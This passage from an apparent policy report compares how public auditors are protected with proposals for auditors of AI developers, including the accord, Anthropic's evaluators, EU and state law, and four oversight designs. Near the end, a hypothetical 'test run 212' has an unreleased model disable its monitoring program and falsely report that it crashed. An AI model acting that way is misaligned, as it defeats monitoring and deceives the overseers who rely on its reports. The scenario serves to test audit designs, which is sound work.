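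Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have kept benefiting from a reputation for leniency, so rechecks alone would have been a weak deterrent. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for real measurements. A generous fee without rechecks would have let auditors keep the money, skip the work and perhaps take a bribe. This reasoning about incentives is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

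British law forbids performance pay for the Comptroller and Auditor General. In Gujarat, however, an engineer with no stake in the plant repeated the auditor's measurement and a formula fixed the bonus, so it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the auditor. Nobody can check this way whether the NAO described a failing programme severely enough. The Gujarat result therefore probably applies better to financial audits than to performance audits, and an AGI developer's auditor would face both kinds of question.

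### Other evidence on who hires and pays

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who hires the auditor, although they are artificial. In *Auditors and Corporate Governance* (2008), the economist Mark Schelker summarises several, including one in which Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike set up an experimental market and varied who hired the auditor. Auditors reported more objectively when investors chose them directly. The question needed a laboratory because company law offers nothing quite like this arrangement, since managers or directors normally pick the auditor.

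Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked professional auditors to judge the accounting in five cases. They asked half of the auditors to imagine that the company under review had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was 30% more likely to conclude that the company's accounts complied with the rules, even though no money or jobs were at stake.

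That experiment is a problem for any protection that works by removing fear, because the auditors had nothing to fear and still favoured an imaginary client. If a hypothetical tie can bias auditors, a real tie to the politicians who chose them could keep doing so well after their jobs became secure. The experiment supports the objection about loyalty that senators raised over Eric Ueland. The same concern applies to an auditor's ties with Congress or Parliament, although these do less harm as long as the legislature is not the body under audit.

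Credit ratings provide some evidence from a real market. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experimental results.

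### Do truthful reports change conduct?

About six months after the last audits in Gujarat, the researchers measured pollution again at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new audit system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

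The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and the regulator's records suggest they did so because an honest report put them at greater risk of being shut down than slightly dirty plants. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

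Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose municipalities and has then audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to compare municipalities that had already been audited with others that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* gives the sample as 1,949 municipalities from 2006 to 2013.

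Voters also reacted to the audits. In earlier work on the 2004 municipal elections, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that mayors did worse when an audit published before the vote had exposed corruption, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. But legal and other penalties outside elections were probably the main reason corruption fell afterwards, since the later paper's model of politicians' incentives attributes most of the fall to them.

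An 8% reduction is modest but worth having. It counts only corruption that auditors can find in federal money, so some mayors may have learned to hide corruption better or moved it to local funds. Schelker cites a similar result from outside Brazil, a field experiment in Indonesia by Benjamin Olken in which a higher probability of audit reduced wasteful public spending.

The Brazilian evidence cannot show what an auditor's independence adds, because every municipality in the sample had the same auditor. That auditor, Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General, also had little of GAO's protection. It belongs to the federal executive, and the President can at any time dismiss the minister who heads it. Its audits still worked, because the mayors being audited had no say over its leadership or budget. Tenure may still be necessary, since the same minister might find it much harder to expose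 corruption in the President's own office than in a small town.

In both countries, someone other than the auditors could punish the violations they found. A regulator in Gujarat could shut off the power, and prosecutors, judges and voters could impose penalties in Brazil. GAO often lacks such support, as the dispute over the $810 million showed. These experiments therefore support using an honest auditor most strongly where a bad report leads to a penalty.

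### Term lengths and term limits

None of the evidence so far favours long terms. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors to plants afresh each year, and reporting improved because plants could no longer choose their auditors, not because auditors had secure jobs. Under the old system, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years, but the plant chose the replacement, and false reporting was still widespread.

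Several studies of company audits have found that companies with the same auditor for longer report more reliable earnings or borrow more cheaply. But those auditors stayed because their clients kept rehiring them, which is almost the opposite of serving a secure single term. Schelker also points out that troubled companies change auditors more often than healthy ones, so a new auditor may appear to cause problems that were already there.

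Nicholas Dopuch, Ronald King and Rachel Schwartz avoided this problem in an experiment by imposing the rules at random. Auditors reported more independently when they had to give up the client after a fixed time. In a later theoretical model by Bryan Church and Ping Zhang, compulsory rotation can also help, but whether it does depends on the length of the period and on how much it costs a new auditor to learn the job.

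#### Auditors in the American states

Schelker found a better comparison in the American states, where constitutions and statutes set different terms for state auditors. Poor work doesn't shorten a term fixed by a constitution, so cause and effect are easier to separate than in company research. Schelker compared these rules with Moody's ratings of the states' long-term bonds from 1990 to 1999, using 283 yearly observations and adjusting for debt, income, unemployment and many other factors. He left out the few states where the executive appoints the auditor.

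The clearest result was that states limiting their auditor to two four-year terms had ratings about three-quarters of a category higher. A category is one step on Moody's scale, such as from Aa2 to Aa1. Giving the auditor a fixed term, rather than having them serve at the legislature's pleasure, made no reliable difference to ratings.

Schelker also found signs that ratings were best when auditors' terms were of medium length. He attributed this to inexperience in auditors with short terms and cosiness in those with long ones. He did not calculate the best length, but his estimates imply one. If a rating depends on term length *t* through *at* − *bt*², it peaks at *t* = *a*/(2*b*). His most complete model has *a* = 0.321 and *b* = 0.036, which puts the peak at about 4.5 years. In seven of his eight estimates, the peak falls between 3.5 and 5.5 years.

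This result deserves little weight, although at face value it would count against a fifteen-year term. First, Schelker counted auditors who served at the legislature's pleasure as having a term of zero years, and they made up about a third of his observations. The supposed weakness of short terms may therefore partly reflect auditors with no term at all. Second, when he returned to the subject in *The influence of auditor term length and term limits* (2012), he found no clear evidence that term length mattered, although the result for term limits held up.

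Schelker found that states where the auditor was easier to dismiss had better credit ratings, which is some evidence against protections like GAO's. He scored each state from 0, where a single committee or official could dismiss the auditor, to 3, where nobody could before the term ended. The relationship was strong in his preferred models but not statistically significant in the simpler ones.

His explanation is that an auditor whom the executive did not choose may work harder if someone else can dismiss them for doing the job badly. He expected easy dismissal to do harm where the executive could influence the decision, but too few states were like this to test it. If he is right, an auditor needs strong protection from the audited body and less from the outside body that can dismiss them. This is closer to the British arrangement, although a government with a Commons majority may influence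 the outside body's decision.

#### How far the state results go

A credit rating is a poor measure of honest auditing because it records an agency's opinion of whether a state will repay its debts, and an auditor has only a small, indirect effect on that. A difference of three-quarters of a category looks suspiciously large for a rule about one official's time in office. States with auditor term limits may be better run in other ways, and Schelker couldn't rule this out by comparing the same state before and after a change, because the rules hardly ever changed.

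The sample also included only about three states with limits, since 8.8% of his observations (about 25 of 283) came from such states and each state contributed roughly eight. An unusual budget or a lucky decade in one of them could have produced much of the effect.

Even if the effect is real, it supports GAO's ban on reappointment more than its fifteen-year term. An auditor in the second of two permitted terms cannot seek renewal, just like the Comptroller General. But an eight-year limit also breaks up comfortable relationships between auditors and officials. The data cannot separate these two explanations, and if the second is right, a fifteen-year term is too long.

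No state in the sample gave its auditor a term of more than ten years, so the British term is at the top of the sample's range and the American term is above it.

### Comparisons between countries

National audit offices seem to vary more than those of American states. *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?* (Blume and Voigt, 2011) compares audit offices in up to 40 countries by their independence, mandate, organisational model, and how far their recommendations took effect. It tests whether differences in any of these went with better fiscal policy, more effective and less corrupt government, or higher productivity.

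Blume and Voigt found that independence had no clear effect on any of the outcomes they studied. An earlier version of their paper, *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2007), was subtitled "Supremely Superfluous?" They did find that people perceived more corruption in countries where the audit office is organised as a court, as in France, but GAO and the NAO do not follow that model.

The question is reasonable, but a sample of 40 countries is too small to settle it. In a simple comparison of two measures, a researcher with that sample has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, by the usual standard of significance, only if it is about 0.43 or stronger. Audit arrangements would then have to account for almost a fifth of the variation between countries in, say, corruption. That is too much to expect, given everything else that affects corruption, so an effect of realistic size could easily go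 undetected.

The data were also pieced together from a survey of audit offices in the early 1990s and another of budget practices in 2003. Countries do not choose their audit arrangements at random. A government with serious corruption may come under pressure to strengthen its auditor, which would make strong auditors look ineffective.

By contrast, the World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2023) states that independence is associated with less corruption, better fiscal management and more public trust, but it gives no figures for the relationship. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because governments that behave well have less reason to interfere with their auditors. The Bank also promotes independent audit offices, so it is not neutral. Its claim and Blume and Voigt's finding are both weak evidence.

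### How independent audit offices are

Two international indices measure audit offices' independence but not its effects. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports public audit offices around the world, surveys them every three years, most recently in 2023, when it covered 166 offices. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) reports an average score of 73 out of 100, the third decline in a row.

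| Measure | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall independence score | 73 out of 100 | Down 1 point since 2020 |
| Legal framework score | 66 out of 100 | Down from 68 in 2020 |
| Offices with full access to information | 44% or 46% | Down from 70% in 2017 |
| Average share of reports published | 69% | Down from 77% in 2020 |

The falls in access to records and in publication matter more than the one-point drop, which is trivial by itself. OECD/IDI give two slightly different figures for full access, but by either figure, most audit offices now have trouble getting the records they need.

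The offices supplied these answers themselves, and an auditor under real intimidation may report no problems while one in a free country complains about a minor delay. Emergency cases have the same problem. Between 2018 and 2025, IDI opened 18 cases over threats to an office's independence, and half were in Europe. European governments are probably not the world's worst offenders, but their auditors may feel safer asking for help.

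The survey is more useful for showing where pressure arises. Between 2021 and 2023, 10% of heads of audit offices reported undue interference in their own work, but 44% of offices reported interference in their budgets, including cuts and late payments. Three-quarters of offices have to submit their budget through the finance ministry, which they audit, and only 20% send it straight to the legislature.

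These figures fit GAO's recent experience, in which the pressure fell on its budget and not on Dodaro's job. Secure jobs may be the reason so few heads report interference, but the survey can't show whether they are. Even so, a designer with limited political influence would be wise to use some of it to protect the office's budget.

For the World Bank's index, outside assessors score each country on ten indicators, using documents and professional judgement instead of the offices' own answers. El-Chami reports in *Perspectives from the World Bank on SAI Independence through the Independence Index* that only two countries reached the highest level of independence in the first round, in 2021. OECD/IDI report that only 22 of the 118 countries fully met the standard for control over staffing.

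A second round in 2023 covered 120 countries and again found the main weaknesses in funding and staffing. El-Chami, who works for the Bank, also sees progress, especially in transparency and in offices' freedom to run their own audits. IDI's scores for publication and access, however, have been falling. The two indices use different methods and cover different countries, so both could be right, but their disagreement is a reason to distrust any confident statement about the global trend. They agree much more closely that funding is a problem.

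Neither index provides much evidence about the value of legal protection, because law and practice often differ. OECD/IDI asked 50 audit offices what strengthens their independence. Informal factors, such as trust, professional norms and relationships with politicians, made up 58% of the answers, and legal factors made up 42%. When asked what interferes with their independence, the offices named legal factors more often, by 57% to 43%. These are opinions from a small group, but they suggest that Blume and Voigt may have found so little because countries with nearly the same audit law can treat their auditors quite differently.

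## Who hires and dismisses the auditors of AI developers today

Large AI developers mostly choose their own outside auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. They also decide what the auditors may see and can usually dismiss them. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, but the promise lets them keep these powers. European law lets a public authority send in its own experts in some cases, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they do.

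### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks for at companies building the most capable models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

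1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
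4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this, receives the internal and external auditors' reports, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of the four layers sends the auditor's report to anyone outside the company. The board committee comes closest to an outside body, and independent directors could protect an auditor from an angry chief executive. But they owe their duties to the company, and its shareholders or founders usually decide who sits on the board. American law already makes the equivalent committee at a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the firm that audits its accounts. The accord's committee oversees the safety auditor, but it is the company that promises to hire one.

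The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, under which each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. The companies must also announce by that date how they will implement technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

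Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can also hire its auditor a month before it has to have any minimum standards, so the auditor may start work with no agreed standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so the company has a large part in deciding what counts as a pass.

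The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". For now, a company that missed a deadline would face bad publicity and displeasure from the White House, which may be enough to get an auditor hired. That pressure is much less likely to protect the auditor afterwards, because a company could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one in February and still have kept its promise.

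### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that assesses safety controls it helped a developer design. In financial auditing, American law forbids a firm to design the accounting systems of a listed company it audits. An auditor could also accept a narrow assignment and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system.

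Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so rules requiring accreditation would probably bring it business. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a similar interest. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he calls for rules, which would also protect auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't." Despite these commercial interests, their main point is correct and easy to check against the accord.

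Desai's proposed remedies are less convincing. Minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of auditors' work would all help, particularly the review, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An assurance firm such as Schellman is good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures. A technical evaluator tests what a model can do and tries to make it misbehave. Desai acknowledges that neither skill automatically qualifies someone for the other job. A company could therefore hire a competent assurance firm that confirmed every control was running as designed, while no independent party checked whether the controls were strong enough for the model.

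Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An evaluator who tests only the model may also miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Financial auditors can settle many arguments with a client by citing accounting standards. AI evaluators have fewer such standards, so more depends on whether they are free to disagree with the developer.

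### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented so far, and it has engaged two different kinds of evaluator. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published eleven days before the accord, announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test models and safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. They should be able to observe a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

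Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what independent evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will itself pay Accenture, although the company says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so, but this does not make Accenture any more independent.

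On the same day as the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions are that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they write, disclose their methods, access and terms, and have no other significant business with the developer.

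Accenture appears to fail the last condition. In December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help large companies use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture gains when customers trust Claude, and a damning safety report could hurt its sales. It could survive losing Anthropic's fees, since $1 billion over five years averages about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people writing the report work for a much smaller unit, Faculty, which may care much more about keeping the contract.

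#### METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is in a stronger position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no shares in the developer and do not depend on it financially.

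METR can probably meet that test. In August it reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it need not earn its living from the companies it evaluates. But Anthropic still has other leverage. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the six METR staff with equipment and office space. It cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls within them. If Anthropic read the categories broadly, this could become a partial veto.

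Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work full-time inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public regulator, so a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot remove them. METR has no such authority behind it. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR would keep its donors but lose the access that makes its work valuable, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

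METR's earlier work shows how much access developers may be willing to give an outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside developers would act against the developers' intentions. This included access to the models' raw written reasoning, which developers usually keep from the public. METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Such statements are useful because readers can then tell when a missing passage matters.

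METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of an Anthropic risk report and drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The White House has sometimes given GAO less access. But these companies volunteered, and their willingness to share files for a pilot study is weak evidence of what they would do during a serious dispute.

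*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier METR post, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's role has grown since then, and the accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor, so Anthropic may be able to use METR to meet the December deadline.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Until governments provide such support, METR's protections come from its donors, its reputation and an agreement with the company it evaluates.

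### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not generally require them to hire an outside auditor. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for these models as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models.

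The code allows two exceptions. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks are already well understood, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. It must explain its choice of evaluators, or their absence, in a report to the Commission's AI Office. After release, it must also give independent researchers free access for testing, and it may not retaliate against those who publish their findings and follow the code's rules on responsible testing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

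The Commission has the strongest power over outside assessment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce its right to evaluate a model, either because a developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt or to investigate a serious risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer does not choose these experts and cannot dismiss them, which makes this the only arrangement here that resembles legislative audit. But the Commission appoints experts for a particular case, so they do not return every year as an auditor would. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own use.

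California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that outside evaluators were hardly involved. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

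The California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could make a voluntary audit more secure. If a company wrote the accord's promise of an outside auditor into its framework, the state's attorney general could penalise it for breaking the promise. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This would give an auditor some protection from a quiet dismissal, but the company could still dismiss it publicly.

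New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Earlier drafts of both states' bills would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030 in California's case, but legislators removed the requirement.

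| Law | Outside assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Expected of developers that sign the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also make its own evaluation | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure only | Developer | $1 million per violation |
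| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Disclosure only | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 30,000 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. The European fine is large enough to matter, but a company pays it for breaking the Act, not for ignoring an evaluator's advice.

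### Proposals for better audits

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argues for auditors on the company's own staff. In many large companies, operating staff manage day-to-day risks, and risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors then check the work of both groups and report directly to the board. Schuett argues that such a team could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and take reports from whistleblowers.

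Under the usual standards of the internal audit profession, the board, rather than the chief executive, approves the appointment, pay and removal of the head of internal audit. This is better than having an auditor who answers to the managers whose work is under review. It is also fairly easy to arrange, since a company can do it without waiting for a law or for a market in outside auditors to develop. The second and fourth layers of the White House accord look like a loose version of this arrangement.

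Schuett admits that senior management can capture internal auditors and that the team's work depends on the quality of its people. An internal auditor protected only by the board may also be vulnerable in a serious conflict, because the directors can lose their own seats. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff and investors objected so strongly that he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

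Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which focuses on outside auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define the auditor's task as verifying developers' safety and security claims and testing their practices against standards, with secure access to confidential information. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of an AI system to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

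These levels would make it harder to present a brief check as a thorough one, which is one of Desai's worries. They deal mainly with how deeply an auditor looks, but to protect independence the paper also recommends disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. It also encourages looking for ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

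Standard contract terms could give auditors considerable protection against dismissal if they required a developer to give public reasons for dropping an auditor, or to let the departing auditor talk to its replacement. Payment is harder to fix by contract, because someone other than the developer has to collect the money and decide how much to spend. AVERI, like the accounting firms, has an interest in the growth of auditing, although it studies and promotes audits rather than selling them.

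Schuett's proposal would leave the choice of auditor inside the company, and AVERI's would limit the developer's choice but might not remove it. Either would improve on the accord's minimum terms. Under those terms, an auditor hired by the developer is less protected than the heads of GAO and the NAO on every point compared.

| Lever | Auditor hired under the accord | GAO | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
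| Appointment | Developer chooses | President nominates; Senate confirms | Prime Minister proposes with the opposition chair's agreement; Commons votes |
| Dismissal | Developer, subject to the contract | Congress, on listed grounds or by impeachment | Both Houses of Parliament; no grounds needed |
| Term | Set by the contract; renewable | Fifteen years; no second term | Ten years; no second term |
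| Money | Developer pays | Congress votes the budget each year | Commons votes the budget each year, after the Public Accounts Commission reviews it |
| Records | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Legal right with exceptions; hard to enforce against the White House | Legal right, backed by the Committee of Public Accounts |
| Report | Goes to a committee of the developer's board; publication depends on the contract | Goes to Congress and usually the public | Goes to Parliament and the public |

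## Tying an AGI developer's auditor to an outside body

A statute, a company charter or a treaty could fairly easily stop an AGI developer's management from choosing, paying or dismissing its auditor by giving those powers to someone else. Finding an outside body that can make the developer respond to the auditor's findings is harder. In the United States these two aims conflict, because a well-protected auditor can't give orders, and adding that power would make the position hard to protect.

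### Four designs

The outside body could be a legislature working through its existing audit office, a legislature working through a new auditor, a private trust, or a group of governments. All four designs borrow from published proposals, but no proposal seems to describe any of them in full, so each is partly hypothetical.

In the simplest design, Congress would give GAO a legal right to inspect a developer's safety records and unreleased models. Members of Congress already ask GAO for help with AI. In a letter of 18 February 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) asked it to examine federal and state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that the chairmen who made the request wanted to know where federal law could apply. GAO can do that work without entering a developer's offices. Nobody appears to have proposed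 that GAO audit the developers themselves.

Congress could instead create a separate auditor that works only on AGI developers and reports to the legislature. In the most similar designs, the body answers to the executive or supervises private firms. The most detailed of these is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require each of the largest developers, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

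Other proposals also focus on supervising the auditors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's SB 813 would create a commission to set standards for AI auditors, with procedures for suspending or ending their registration. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees the accounting firms of American listed companies. It would accredit AI auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones, while the government would keep final approval of its standards.

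A developer could also bind itself through a charter or contract that lets an outside trust appoint and dismiss the auditor. Anthropic has used a trust for a related purpose. It said in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, would gain the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. Giving such a trust power over an auditor would be a modest legal step, but no developer is known to have done this.

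Finally, several governments could appoint an auditor together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project led by a coalition of democracies and modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments once shared communications satellites. Its governance outline does not include a joint auditor, so that idea is hypothetical. Governments have at least begun to test AI together. Brundage and colleagues mention a joint exercise on AI agents, announced in July 2025, that involved eight countries and the European Commission.

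### A hidden test result

Suppose a developer is using an unreleased model for its own research. In test run 212, the model switches off a program that monitors it and then reports that the program crashed. Management leaves the run out of its summary for the board and keeps using the model. The auditor notices that the run numbers skip from 211 to 213, obtains the missing log, and writes a report that management wants to block.

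The table compares the four designs on the assumption that Congress gives a new auditor protections like GAO's and funds it through a levy on developers.

| Step | GAO with new access | New statutory auditor | Trust's auditor | Joint auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the auditor | Congress, on listed grounds or by impeachment | Congress, on listed grounds or by impeachment | Trustees | Member governments, by vote |
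| Cut its money | Congress, each year | Congress, by changing the levy | Developer, unless the trust holds the money in advance | Member governments |
| Deny access | Developer, until a court intervenes | Developer, at the risk of fines | Developer, until a court or arbitrator intervenes | Project managers or the host government |
| Block publication | The member of Congress who requested the report, for up to 30 days | Nobody, if the statute says so | Developer, if a court agrees | Member governments, on security grounds |
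| Act on the report | Congress and regulators | Congress and regulators | Trustees, if they can replace directors | Member governments |

#### Getting the log

The log of run 212 exists only on the developer's computers, so management's easiest move is to stall. GAO could issue a subpoena and then sue, which might take months. A trust suing to enforce a contract would be no faster, unless the contract named an arbitrator who had to rule within days.

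Fines might speed things up, depending on the size of the company. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer in the top tier up to $1 million for each day it refused its verifier access. That tier covers only companies with more than $5 billion of revenue over the previous three years, so a year of refusal could cost the smallest of them about 22% of its average annual revenue. A developer earning $50 billion a year would lose about 0.7%, and it might decide that keeping the verifier out for a month was worth $30 million.

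As a simpler remedy, the bill also requires the verifier to describe in its report any material limit on its access. If the developer refused to hand over run 212, regulators and directors would at least learn of the refusal.

An auditor's access to an international project could depend on where the project's data centres are. Forethought proposes putting half of them in the United States, where the American government could refuse entry to a foreign auditor regardless of what the treaty said.

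#### Dismissing the auditor or cutting its money

A developer could lobby Congress to dismiss the Comptroller General over run 212, but it would have to persuade both chambers, and embarrassing a company is not one of the listed grounds for removal. A new auditor could have the same protection. GAO might still be a poor choice if the Senate confirms Eric Ueland, because a developer on good terms with the White House would have less to fear from an auditor who came from there.

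A trust protects the auditor only as well as the trustees are protected. If the developer's board chooses the trustees, management regains its influence indirectly. Letting trustees choose their own successors avoids this problem but leaves them accountable to no one.

Under Forethought's voting rules, the joint auditor's security would depend on whether the treaty classified a dismissal as an ordinary or a major decision. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could dismiss the auditor alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six governments if there were nine founders, as the proposal suggests. The United States could not meet that threshold alone, but the other members could not dismiss the auditor without its support either, because they would have only 48% of the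 votes.

The trust is especially vulnerable if the developer pays the auditor's costs year by year, because the developer can stop paying after a bad report and leave the trust to sue. The developer could instead set aside the full amount at the start, which would be about $250 million for an auditor that cost $50 million a year for five years. A company that spends billions on training models could afford this, and would probably agree to it more readily before the auditor had found anything.

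A levy fixed in law would spare a new statutory auditor the yearly vote that exposes GAO to cuts. Companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier must have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Five such companies would together have spent an average of at least $16.7 billion a year, and a 0.5% levy on that spending would raise $83 million. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at £66 million.

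#### Stopping the report

A report is hardest to stop if it reaches several people at once. The FRONTIER Act handles this well by requiring its verifier to send each report simultaneously to the developer and to the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security, so management could not keep run 212 from the government. The verifier must also send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

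The developer could, however, dismiss the verifier the next day, because it hires and pays the verifier and the bill's verification rules set no limit on dismissal. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each regular report, which the verifier writes at least every six months, but the bill does not require it to publish supplemental reports. The public might therefore not learn about run 212 until the next regular report, and perhaps not then if the developer had grounds to redact it.

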